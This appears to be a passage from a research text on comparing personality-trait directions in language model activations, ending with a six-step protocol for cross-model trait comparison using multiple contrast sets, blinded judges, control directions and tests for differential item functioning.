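A correction this large may not be an improvement. In a separate test with 17 models, Luo and colleagues scored answers both by their option labels (A, B, C) and by the full text of the options. The two resulting rankings correlated at 0.98, but the correlation fell to 0.88 after the researchers adjusted the label-based ranking for label effects. Adjusting projections for an estimated bias could likewise make them worse, so researchers should check adjusted scores against behavior.

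A similar map of personas and trait directions could be a useful first step. If directions with the same framing clustered together, researchers would know before comparing any groups that the framing affects which personas score high.

### A minimum protocol

A researcher who wants to compare a trait between two models, or between two contexts, could combine these methods as follows.

1. Build at least four directions per model from contrast sets that share no framings or questions, and preferably have different authors. Six or eight would be better, since some may turn out to have DIF. Fix the layer, the token rule and the reference set before looking at the comparison.

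2. Run the same personas in both models at several intensities of the trait. A factor analysis needs roughly 350 distinct personas per model, while regressions on single directions can manage with fewer. Check that behavior changes across the whole range. In *PERSONA*, questionnaire scores for conscientiousness leveled off as steering got stronger, possibly because the model was already close to the maximum, and such a plateau could pass for a difference in loadings.

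3. Measure behavior on new replies that played no part in building the directions. Use judges from companies other than the models' developers, hide which model wrote each reply, and have people rate a few hundred of the same replies. Estimate the reliability of the ratings and correct for it.

4. Put control directions through the same analysis, such as Noël's sign-flipped ones and a direction for reply length. A length direction may well have equal intercepts and loadings in both models, because it measures length equally well in both. Passing an invariance test therefore counts in favor of a trait direction only if its scores also track judged behavior better than the controls do.

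5. Report the size of each intercept and loading difference in score points, and how much it changes the average over all directions, along with any significance tests. A shift of 0.8 on one direction out of four matters little if the models differ by 3 points, and accounts for everything if they differ by 0.2. Compute the intervals by resampling both personas and questions.

6. Recompute the comparison without the directions that have DIF, and compare the result with what happens after dropping the same number of directions at random. If the models change places only in the first case, the original order depended on the directions with DIF. If they change places in both, there were too few directions to rank the models in the first place.
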